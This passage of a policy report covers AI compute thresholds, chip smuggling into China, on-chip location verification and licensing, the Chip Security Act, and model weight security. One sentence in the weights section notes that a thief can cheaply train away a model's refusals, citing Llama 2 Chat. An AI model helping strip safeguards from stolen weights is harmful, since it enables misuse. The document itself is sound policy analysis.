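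Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the count rising faster each year. Many of these models will be far from the frontier. If growth has continued at its historical rate, the largest runs were already about sixteen times the American threshold by May 2026. That threshold covered no existing model in 2023, but it would now cover many ordinary ones and miss small models whose abilities would have alarmed regulators when they chose it.

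It is therefore unclear which way a regulator should move the threshold. Lowering it by a factor of three each year would keep the capability in the example covered, but would also bring startups and academics under the law. Tying it to the largest existing model, for instance at a tenth of that model's compute, would keep the number of regulated companies small. But the law would then stop covering a capability that had worried regulators a few years earlier, whether or not society had learned to cope with it. Heim and Koessler think better defenses might justify letting that happen. They also expect regulators to raise the threshold if large models prove safer than feared.

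The EU AI Act tells the Commission to take account of both better algorithms and more efficient hardware when it updates the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. More efficient chips let more people afford 10^25 operations, but do not change what those operations can produce.

### Reasoning at run time

A developer can also improve a finished model by having it do more work on each question, such as reasoning at length before answering or producing many answers and picking the best. None of this adds to training compute, so a model below a threshold might become as capable as those above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

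A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much compute at run time might be unable to use most of it unless researchers first spent a long time developing better methods. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They did not expect such methods to let a small model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the methods work better on larger models.

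That addresses the worry about which model will be the best, but regulators care about how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. At the upper estimate, a developer who trained a model with 10^25 operations could make it perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^26. A cyberattack carried out with the improved model would be just as harmful if larger models had improved too. Heim and Koessler suggested leaving a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. The EU threshold is lower than the American one by that factor, though nothing suggests that legislators chose it for this reason.

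A model is trained once, but each customer decides how long it runs before answering. If the threshold also counted run-time compute, the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another. Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's answers, is another way to stay below a threshold.

One proposed replacement is "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better algorithms. In the example above, the run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would still have an effective compute of 10^26, because the same performance would have required that many operations two years earlier. This solves the efficiency problem in principle, but a regulator would have to choose a measure of performance and get companies to reveal how much their methods had improved. Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation for now.

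LawAI would instead make California's reporting duty depend on the developer. Once a company had trained a frontier model, it would have to report serious incidents involving any of its foundation models, including smaller ones and those it never releases. This might matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, for which an unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible. Public data do not confirm whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train that model, so an outsider cannot tell whether it counts as a frontier model under SB 53 as it stands.

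## What did CNAS do with its grants, and what is known about chip smuggling?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) used Open Philanthropy's money first for an essay on the dangers of new technology and later for a multi-year program on AI. A June 2025 study from that program estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 restricted AI chips into China in 2024. The figure is very uncertain because it comes from multiplying a guess about the number of sellers by a guess about how much each sold. American prosecutors have since alleged a single scheme involving $2.5 billion worth of chips. Large-scale smuggling is therefore hard to doubt, although nobody knows the total.

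### From Danzig's essay to compute

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $260,000 so that Richard Danzig could revise and publish his work on technological risk. The result was *Technology Roulette*, and a larger grant in September 2018 paid for him to present its argument to more people. CNAS had other donors for its AI work, including the Carnegie Corporation, which began funding a two-year project on AI and international security that same month.

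These early projects were mostly about preventing accidents and miscalculation. CNAS used one Open Philanthropy grant to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to find ways to stop military AI from starting a conflict by mistake. Another grant, in October 2020, supported the work of Paul Scharre, who was CNAS's director of studies by 2022.

CNAS (2022) took up compute governance through the multi-year program it announced on August 17, a month after Open Philanthropy's $5.1 million grant. The subject became prominent seven weeks later, when the United States restricted chip exports to China in October. The program would also study catastrophic AI failures and the Defense Department's checks on its own AI systems. CNAS later replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the program's name. It now lists loss of control over AI agents among the program's concerns, alongside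 cyberattacks and biological weapons, and still includes "opportunities for compute governance".

The smuggling research was meant to protect America's "compute advantage" over China. This is in slight tension with Danzig's essay, since he had warned against treating that kind of goal as an end in itself.

### Who pays for CNAS

Four donors each gave CNAS $500,000 or more in the year to September 2023: Open Philanthropy, the arms maker Northrop Grumman, an Air Force office, and Schwab Charitable, which passes on its clients' donations. The Japanese embassy, Google's charity and CSET each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. CSET got most of its own money from Open Philanthropy, so some of CSET's gift may have come from there too.

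The donor list also includes the chip industry, with gifts from Qualcomm, SK hynix, Intel, the toolmaker Applied Materials and the Semiconductor Industry Association, but not Nvidia. These donors have differing interests in export controls, because chip companies lose sales while a defense contractor may gain from rivalry with China. The list covers all of CNAS, so it does not show who paid for its technology research.

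The acknowledgments in the reports are more useful. Grunewald and Fist (2025) thank Open Philanthropy in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Five months later, Egan, Michaels and Withers thanked Founders Pledge for supporting *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report on how the federal government should detect and respond to AI emergencies. Founders Pledge's grant to CNAS was for work on the same subject, so it probably paid for the report. Both reports came from CNAS's technology program, so it would be a mistake to credit all of the program's AI work to one donor.

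CNAS promises to keep "sole editorial direction and control" over its work. It accepts each gift in a letter that reserves full control over anything the money funds, and it generally refuses anonymous gifts. It takes no institutional positions and states that it does not lobby. But it also promises to use gifts as donors wish, so a donor can influence what CNAS studies without changing its conclusions.

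Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine critical of American military policy, asked whether companies fund think tanks like CNAS because they already agree with them, or whether the think tanks agree because of the funding. CNAS responded by citing its guidelines and donor list. Those don't answer the question, since a think tank can hire people whose views suit its donors without any donor asking for a change. A later Responsible Statecraft article cited a 2016 payment to CNAS as an example of money from the United Arab Emirates that came with conditions.

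### The first estimates, in 2023

IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, which Erich Grunewald and a colleague published in October 2023, estimated how many chips would get through if people linked to China attempted large-scale smuggling. It treated the likelihood of such an attempt as a separate question. In one scenario, a few front companies posed as cloud providers and bought large quantities of chips directly from Nvidia or from server makers.

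Three weeks later, Grunewald and Tim Fist published a version for CNAS. Little was known about smuggling at the time. Their best guess was that hundreds of chips would be smuggled that year, and plausibly the low thousands (CNAS 2023). For 2024, they thought a concerted effort would have a 50 percent chance of smuggling in more than 12,500. Their median estimate in 2025 was eleven times as high. By then they had learned a lot from newspaper investigations, which described brokers selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

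### How the 2025 study reached 140,000

The main part of the model is simple:

chips per year = sellers × chips per seller per month × 12.

The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips, and had verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They assumed a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For ranges this wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month:

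75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips.

The estimate used thousands of random draws from the ranges instead of midpoints. It also included a 20 percent chance that a second route was in use, in which one to ten sham cloud providers each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips and sent at least 40 percent of them to China. The combined median was about 140,000 chips.

The monthly sales figure is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist put the average in news reports at about 200 chips per seller per year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips a year. They assumed higher sales because reporters had described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and sellers who regularly handled hundreds. That is reasonable, but they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to notice large orders, and that their model focuses on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could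 fail.

The CNAS paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled. It says in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" a total of at least 100,000, and in another that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not. Its model supports only the second, weaker claim. If the range is right, smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 percent.

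The authors also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of 1,200 chips in servers or 400 sold singly, which implies

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips.

The listings are much better evidence that a market exists than of its size, because the stock figures come from a single forum, some of the listings were probably fake, and one seller may run several shops.

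Another of their arguments is even weaker. They point out that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. This shows that Chinese developers preferred American chips, but not that they smuggled them, because Nvidia could legally sell China slowed-down versions of its best chips until October 2023. DeepSeek used these slowed-down chips to train V3 and R1, the models that many commentators took as proof that the controls had failed.

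### Indictments and a larger estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. The new half of the method uses a list of twelve alleged cases, which Epoch AI compiled from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases cover about 157,000 chips, many of them newer types than the H100, so they add up to 282,000 H100 equivalents.

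Two cases account for 89 percent of that compute. In the first, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia chips. It accused them of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending servers on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages imply that at least half of the total did.

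The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may be in China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them are.

The other ten cases involve fewer than 30,000 chips in total, but some have stronger evidence. A plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 chips handled by the firm Hao Global reached China. Singapore has charged three people with fraud over the destination of servers worth $390 million. Even without Supermicro and Megaspeed, smuggling had far exceeded the hundreds of chips that CNAS guessed for 2023.

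To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of about 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this choice, since the total would be 1.25 times the number of chips found if investigators had found 80 percent of them, and ten times that number if they had found 10 percent.

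The other half of Epoch AI's method estimates sales inside China, using CNAS's figures for the number of sellers and the volume each one handled. An analyst at ChinaTalk had also started from the CNAS estimate to project smuggling in 2025. The estimates below agree partly because they share inputs.

| Estimate | Year | Median, in chips | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
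| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The figures in the first row are Epoch AI's more exact version of the CNAS result. Grunewald and Fist also commented on Epoch AI's draft, and Open Philanthropy has funded CNAS, IAPS and Epoch AI. A skeptic can fairly object that most of the quantitative work comes from a small group with a common donor, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. The indictments are a better answer to that objection than another estimate would be.

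All these figures leave out Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries through cloud services, which is generally legal.

### What Nvidia and Supermicro reply

Nvidia has responded to reports of smuggling by saying that its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions". It has also argued that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Supermicro says it follows all American export requirements. These statements don't include an alternative estimate of how many chips are smuggled.

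Nvidia's point about its own interests is partly right. If smuggling became rampant, BIS might extend the chip ban to the countries that smugglers pass through, and Nvidia would lose legitimate customers there. In the short run, though, Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or is smuggled to Shenzhen.

The law gives companies little reason to track their chips more closely. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so it can be safer for them not to know where a chip went. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations when they ignore clear warning signs.

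### Shell companies and a small agency

A case first reported by *The Information* shows how smugglers get past the checks. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data center. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, and the rented space was meant to fool the inspectors. Some weeks later, the chips left for China.

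Smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but exposing one can take years. Other smugglers relabel chips as tea or toys. People in the trade told the *Financial Times* that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so a smuggler's customers there face little legal risk.

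Grunewald and Fist also find it suspicious that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, when Southeast Asia had only about 300 AI start-ups. This is weak evidence, because companies often buy for a whole region through an office in Singapore, and a single data center operator can use more chips than hundreds of start-ups.

BIS is poorly equipped to stop chip smuggling. In 2024 it had about $55 million to enforce all its export controls, including those on chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three smuggling cases came to $140 million. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries also restrict its investigations inside China.

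### Proposed remedies

Grunewald and Fist make six recommendations. Chip companies should check their buyers more thoroughly and require their distributors to do the same, and they should add location verification to their chips. BIS should require owners to report transfers of restricted chips, and intelligence agencies should help it map the smuggling networks. Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty, and it should increase BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

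The reporting rule is the most fully developed proposal. Anyone who, within three months, moved more than 100 restricted chips abroad or changed their ownership in a deal involving a foreign party would have to send BIS the serial numbers and the new owner's details by the end of the following month. The proposal includes the text of the regulation, adapted from an existing rule on thermal imaging cameras. The rule would help most with chips that pass through several honest distributors before reaching a dishonest one. A smuggler would lie, but BIS could then see where the trail stopped.

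They argue that the larger budget could pay for itself if BIS collected penalties on just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. That works out to

$122 million / 2,100 ≈ $58,000 per chip.

A fine of that size is plausible for a chip that sold for about $50,000 in the Malaysian case, but it could be hard to collect because a shell company may have no assets by the time anyone finds it. The argument is more convincing for large American companies such as Seagate, which BIS fined $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei.

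CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* also concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, particularly when smugglers combine several tactics. To protect chips in transit, it proposes that the government certify distributors, require them to use approved shipping companies, and replace paper documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would make it harder to divert a shipment on its way from the port, but would not stop a buyer from receiving the chips legally and moving them later, as in the Malaysian case.

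On May 28, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced its project on why compliance fails, which Open Philanthropy funded with its earmarked grant. In the announcement, IST (2025) already blamed "existing loopholes". But in much of the known smuggling, companies lie about where their chips are going, which breaks existing rules rather than exploiting a loophole. If such cases are typical, additional investigators would help more than additional rules. IST's *AI Chip Export Control Initiative* project page still describes the effort as "launching", even though it uses the funder's new name.

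### Which recommendations reached Congress

Three of the six recommendations in the 2025 study had official backing before it came out on June 11. Senators from both parties had introduced a whistleblower bill in April, members of both chambers had introduced bills on location verification in May, and the White House had already requested the $313 million. The study therefore cannot have been the source of these proposals, though it may have helped their supporters.

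Earlier work by Grunewald and Fist could have had some influence. In April 2024, six months after their first CNAS paper, Senator Mitt Romney raised an idea similar to their reporting rule at a hearing on export enforcement. Senator Mike Rounds, the whistleblower bill's sponsor, presented it as a way to prevent the smuggling of AI chips into China, which Grunewald and Fist had been writing about for eighteen months. But newspapers had covered the smuggling extensively by then, and Congress had an obvious model in the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. The only evidence of influence is a weak match in content and timing.

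The reporting rule would be a better test of influence because its details are so unusual. If BIS adopted a rule that applied to more than 100 chips in three months and had the same form as the thermal camera rule, CNAS would have a strong claim to have shaped it.

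## How could chips help enforce the rules, and how far has the idea got?

Researchers have proposed four kinds of hardware-enabled mechanism. The simplest is location verification, which Grunewald and Fist wanted chip companies to add to their products. The others would make chips slow down or stop without a license, limit how many chips an owner can link together, or make it possible to prove what a chip has run. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some check on where exported chips end up. Nvidia had said it would make many foreign cloud companies use its tracking software, but neither step would disable a smuggled chip.

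### Locating a chip by response time

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. To locate a chip, a trusted server in a known place sends it a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The signal has to make the trip twice, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2.

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. If several servers time the chip's replies, it must be in the area that is within range of all of them. A slow reply reveals little about the chip's location, because many things can delay a signal.

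For a server in Singapore, 1,000 km is precise enough. The southern Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to prepare it.

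Brass and Aarne compared timing with two more familiar methods in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 meters | Cheap to fake, and unreliable indoors |
| Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 meters in cities | Insecure, and usually requires an antenna |
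| Response time | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs many trusted servers |

They preferred the least precise method because it is the hardest to fake. Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country seemed feasible, and they thought companies should probably add that feature as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world still posed several unsolved problems.

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The estimates probably differ because the systems would cover different shares of the world. Even $12.5 million is only what 250 chips sold for in the Malaysian smuggling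 case, so cost is a poor reason to reject the idea.

### Offline licensing

A chip with offline licensing runs at full speed only while it holds a valid license, which the manufacturer or a regulator signs cryptographically. After a set number of operations without a renewal, it slows down or stops. Suppose that each license covers 10^21 operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would use one up in

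10^21 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would use 100,000 licenses, so the issuer would also have a rough meter of how much computing each customer did.

Licensing is a much stronger control than location verification. A smuggled chip that does not respond to a location check looks suspicious but still works, whereas an unlicensed chip loses most of its value.

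CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne wrote with Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was current and it had any license it needed. As a short-term step, the paper suggested using a firmware update to add an early version to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling.

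Controls in firmware would be available sooner than controls built into the chip, but would be easier to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking for authorization separately, so that an attacker would have no single point to target. The blocks have to be in the silicon from the start, so they could not be added to the millions of chips already in use.

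### Limits on linking chips

In a 2024 RAND working paper, Kulp and colleagues described a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with other chips in a predefined group. Longview Philanthropy has suggested an alternative, a "dynamic set", which would let an owner rearrange a cluster with approval.

The limit would have to be severe, since BIS found slowed-down chips such as the A800 nearly as good for training as full-speed ones. As a rough illustration, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Moving one copy takes two seconds at the A800's 400 gigabytes a second and 13.5 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. Real clusters divide this work among many chips, but the chips have to exchange updates throughout the run, so the delays at 1 gigabyte a second would be crippling, while those at the A800's speed are only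 a nuisance.

A fixed set of chips could still run finished models that fit within the set, so the design is attractive to someone who wants to sell chips abroad for ordinary commercial use without supplying a frontier training cluster. The design would lose much of its usefulness if developers learned to train across slow connections.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement that a chip produces about its own state, such as which firmware it is running. Google already checks remotely that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised. CNAS wanted attestations to cover the computation a chip performs as well. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, would certify the amount of computation in a training run, or the dataset used, without revealing the developer's secrets. A regulator could then verify a company's report that it had crossed a compute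 threshold.

Proving that one chip has genuine firmware is much easier than proving what a cluster of 25,000 chips did over four months. Longview was still looking for designs in 2025, including sensors that would measure a chip's power use or heat to distinguish training from inference. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. A developer could report honestly on one cluster and do forbidden training on another, which is why CNAS said governments would also need to track who owns data center chips and inspect some of them.

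### What exists, and what an owner could defeat

CNAS found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary parts. iPhones use similar features to block unauthorized apps. The secret key needed for location checks may already be in place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows such a key inside its processors. The institute has an interest here, since it funds research on these mechanisms. It also funds Transformer's publisher, which Transformer disclosed.

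However, companies built these features mainly to protect customers from hackers, not to stop owners from tampering with their own chips. An owner has physical access to the chip and as much time as they want to work on it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. It recommended starting with chips that show visible signs of tampering, which an inspector could check for, and later moving toward chips that resist tampering.

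Even location verification depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with physical access might be able to extract the key. Instead, they propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware, and report up to 100 percent accuracy at recognizing the same chip again. Their tests were small, so it is unclear how well this would work among millions of chips.

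How secure a mechanism must be depends on who owns the chip. The CNAS report separates companies that have little wish to cheat, those that would cheat only if they could hide it, and those that would cheat openly. Longview thinks the first group needs no special hardware and that nothing is likely to stop the last, which includes rival governments, so it wants to build mechanisms for the middle group.

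This division favors location verification for fighting smuggling. The final buyer in China may not care who knows where the chip is, but the Malaysian shell company and its distributor do, because an unanswered check can lead investigators to them. For months or years after the sale, they have to hide that the chips are gone. Licensing has to work against the final buyer, who has the most time to get around it and the least reason to fear being caught.

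### Who paid for the designs

Open Philanthropy funded RAND, CNAS and IAPS, but none of the three founding reports appears in its grant descriptions. *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS produced with IAPS, fits the three-year AI program that Open Philanthropy began funding at CNAS in 2022. The salary grants that IAPS received in early 2024 probably helped pay for the location study. Gifts that Matheny controlled could have helped fund RAND's paper, though that is a guess. Open Philanthropy's grant to Rethink Priorities comes closest to being earmarked for this work, but no specific product appears in its description either.

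The field is also small. Aarne co-wrote two of the three reports, and Fist co-wrote the CNAS smuggling studies that made the problem look urgent. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

Longview issued a call for proposals to turn the ideas in these papers into working devices. It favored designs that could be ready within one to five years, preferably as firmware updates or additions to existing chips. For location verification, it asked for accuracy of 100 to 500 km and listed weaknesses in an early prototype. The prototype's security depended on the server's ordinary processor as well as the AI chip, and nobody had yet assessed whether its keys were safe. Longview also wanted prototypes of licensing on current Nvidia chips and a new organization to build more flexible mechanisms. Its offer to pay people to attack the designs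 was probably the most valuable part, because attacks test whether a mechanism is secure and a written report does not.

### From request for comment to bill

The government was interested in on-chip controls before the reports came out. The Commerce Department asked for comments on such controls in its October 2023 export rule, and CNAS cited that request in January 2024 as a sign of official interest.

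A later export rule is a more specific match. It suggested that data center operators could show compliance with "ping times to nearby secure servers", as Longview noted in its 2025 call. Brass and Aarne had recommended this timing method, and few officials would have thought of it unaided. But the officials could have learned of it elsewhere, since engineers had long used response times to locate computers on the internet, and Brass and Aarne were reviewing existing methods.

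In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told agencies to explore using new and existing location verification features on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. The plan set no requirement for chip companies. Muehlhauser had included verification features in his 2023 list, but Congress was a more obvious source of the idea, because members had introduced the Chip Security Act two months before the plan came out.

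Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties had introduced the House version of the bill on May 15. One was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips himself. He had earlier told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, but the bill included only the tracking. Foster's background makes it hard to credit think tanks with the idea, since he was better placed than most members to think of it himself.

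Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the bill through the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the bill aligned with the Action Plan.

The committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department and industry far more time than the original did. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, quotes the main provisions and compares the two versions.

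| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

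If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first requirement could take until December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms until about the end of 2030.

The bill also uses "mechanism" loosely. Commerce can choose periodic on-site audits instead of anything on the chip, accept security practices that companies already have, and waive parts of the rules that would harm American competitiveness. The law could therefore end up requiring very little of what the researchers designed. The flexibility does help with data centers that stay off the internet and could not answer a timed signal. But an audit on a predictable date is easy to prepare for, as Rehman points out, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for that reason.

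Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the bill the last approval it needed to be included in the final defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Her sources said the text had changed little. She described the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce could still choose between the two.

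### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance. The company told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking software. Its chief executive was about to face questions in Congress about the diversion of chips to China. The software can show export officials where each chip is and that it is genuine, and it covered more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips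 than that.

A program on the customer's server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also attest cryptographically that they are genuine and correctly configured, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 that appears in many smuggling cases, works with the software but lacks that check. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during an audit.

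The system is therefore closest to a continuous stock count. If a company bought 10,000 chips and only 6,000 report in, someone can ask about the rest. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, which would help account for them. But it has announced no start date and no penalty for refusing, so it is too early to say whether the requirement will catch anyone. Even a correct location doesn't show who is renting the chip.

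Nvidia's announcement weakened an argument made by the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs. In March 2026, the association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to prototypes that already work on H100s. Tracking the chips of cooperative customers is evidently feasible, but nobody has shown that it works at scale against customers who are trying to cheat, so the association was right to call it untested in that respect.

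### Backdoors, sales and trust

Critics worry that any added mechanism gives hackers a new way in. The designers reply that location verification needs no secret access, since the chip only signs a message and the owner knows it does. The draft bill also prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

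Those replies are strong for location checks but much weaker for licensing. Anyone who holds or steals the signing keys can cripple every chip that depends on them. Longview listed protecting keys against sabotage as an open research question. Requiring several parties to approve each license would make theft harder. The bill contains no off switch, but Foster plans to propose one next year. His new bill would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

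The low precision of timing helps protect privacy. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so a server could identify the country without identifying the building. Longview wanted mechanisms that keep everything except the necessary fact private. Fleet Intelligence is further from that ideal because it sends a stream of operating data to Nvidia. Customers can inspect the program, which is open source, but they have to trust Nvidia with the data.

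Chip companies also fear that foreign buyers will choose products without tracking. In 2024, CNAS predicted instead that secure chips would increase sales by letting the government replace broad bans with narrow ones. It proposed that Commerce promise companies access to export markets if they added the security features. That bargain is sensible, but the main provisions of the Chip Security Act impose the obligation without promising market access, and companies that expect to pay for the features without gaining a market have good reason to resist.

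Chinese distrust is harder to answer. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. American lawmakers had just proposed putting trackers in exported chips, so the suspicion was not absurd, though China may have had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. If the aim is only to catch smugglers, Chinese distrust does little harm and might reduce demand for smuggled chips.

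Trust in the chips matters far more for an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI, the use that most interests people worried about catastrophe. China would have to believe that an American-designed chip was reporting only what the agreement required. Longview acknowledged that possible backdoors could be a significant barrier to trust. But it gave no priority to detecting them, and offered to fund only surveys and position papers on the problem.

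## What did the funded work on protecting model weights propose, and who took it up?

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five levels of protection against theft and concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest. Google DeepMind has since used the levels in its safety policy. The US government instead issued a rule in January 2025 requiring licenses to export the weights of some advanced models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models for 18 days. That order responded to fears of misuse by people with ordinary access, a problem RAND had left out of its study.

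### What a thief would get

Weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for processing a thousand tokens with a finished model. For the price of the training run, a thief could therefore process at least

($78 million / $0.005) × 1,000 = 15.6 trillion tokens,

about as much text as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. A country under chip controls would still need a lot of chips to offer the stolen model to millions of users, so the controls would not become useless, but a small team of hackers or weapons designers would need very few.

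If someone stole a model's weights, the developer's safeguards would fail completely. A company can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts only while the model runs on machines it controls. A thief can also train away the model's refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat for $200. The company cannot take the weights back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing cases at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

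RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can carry a model's architecture out of the building in their head, and much of the training data is public anyway. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, it would take

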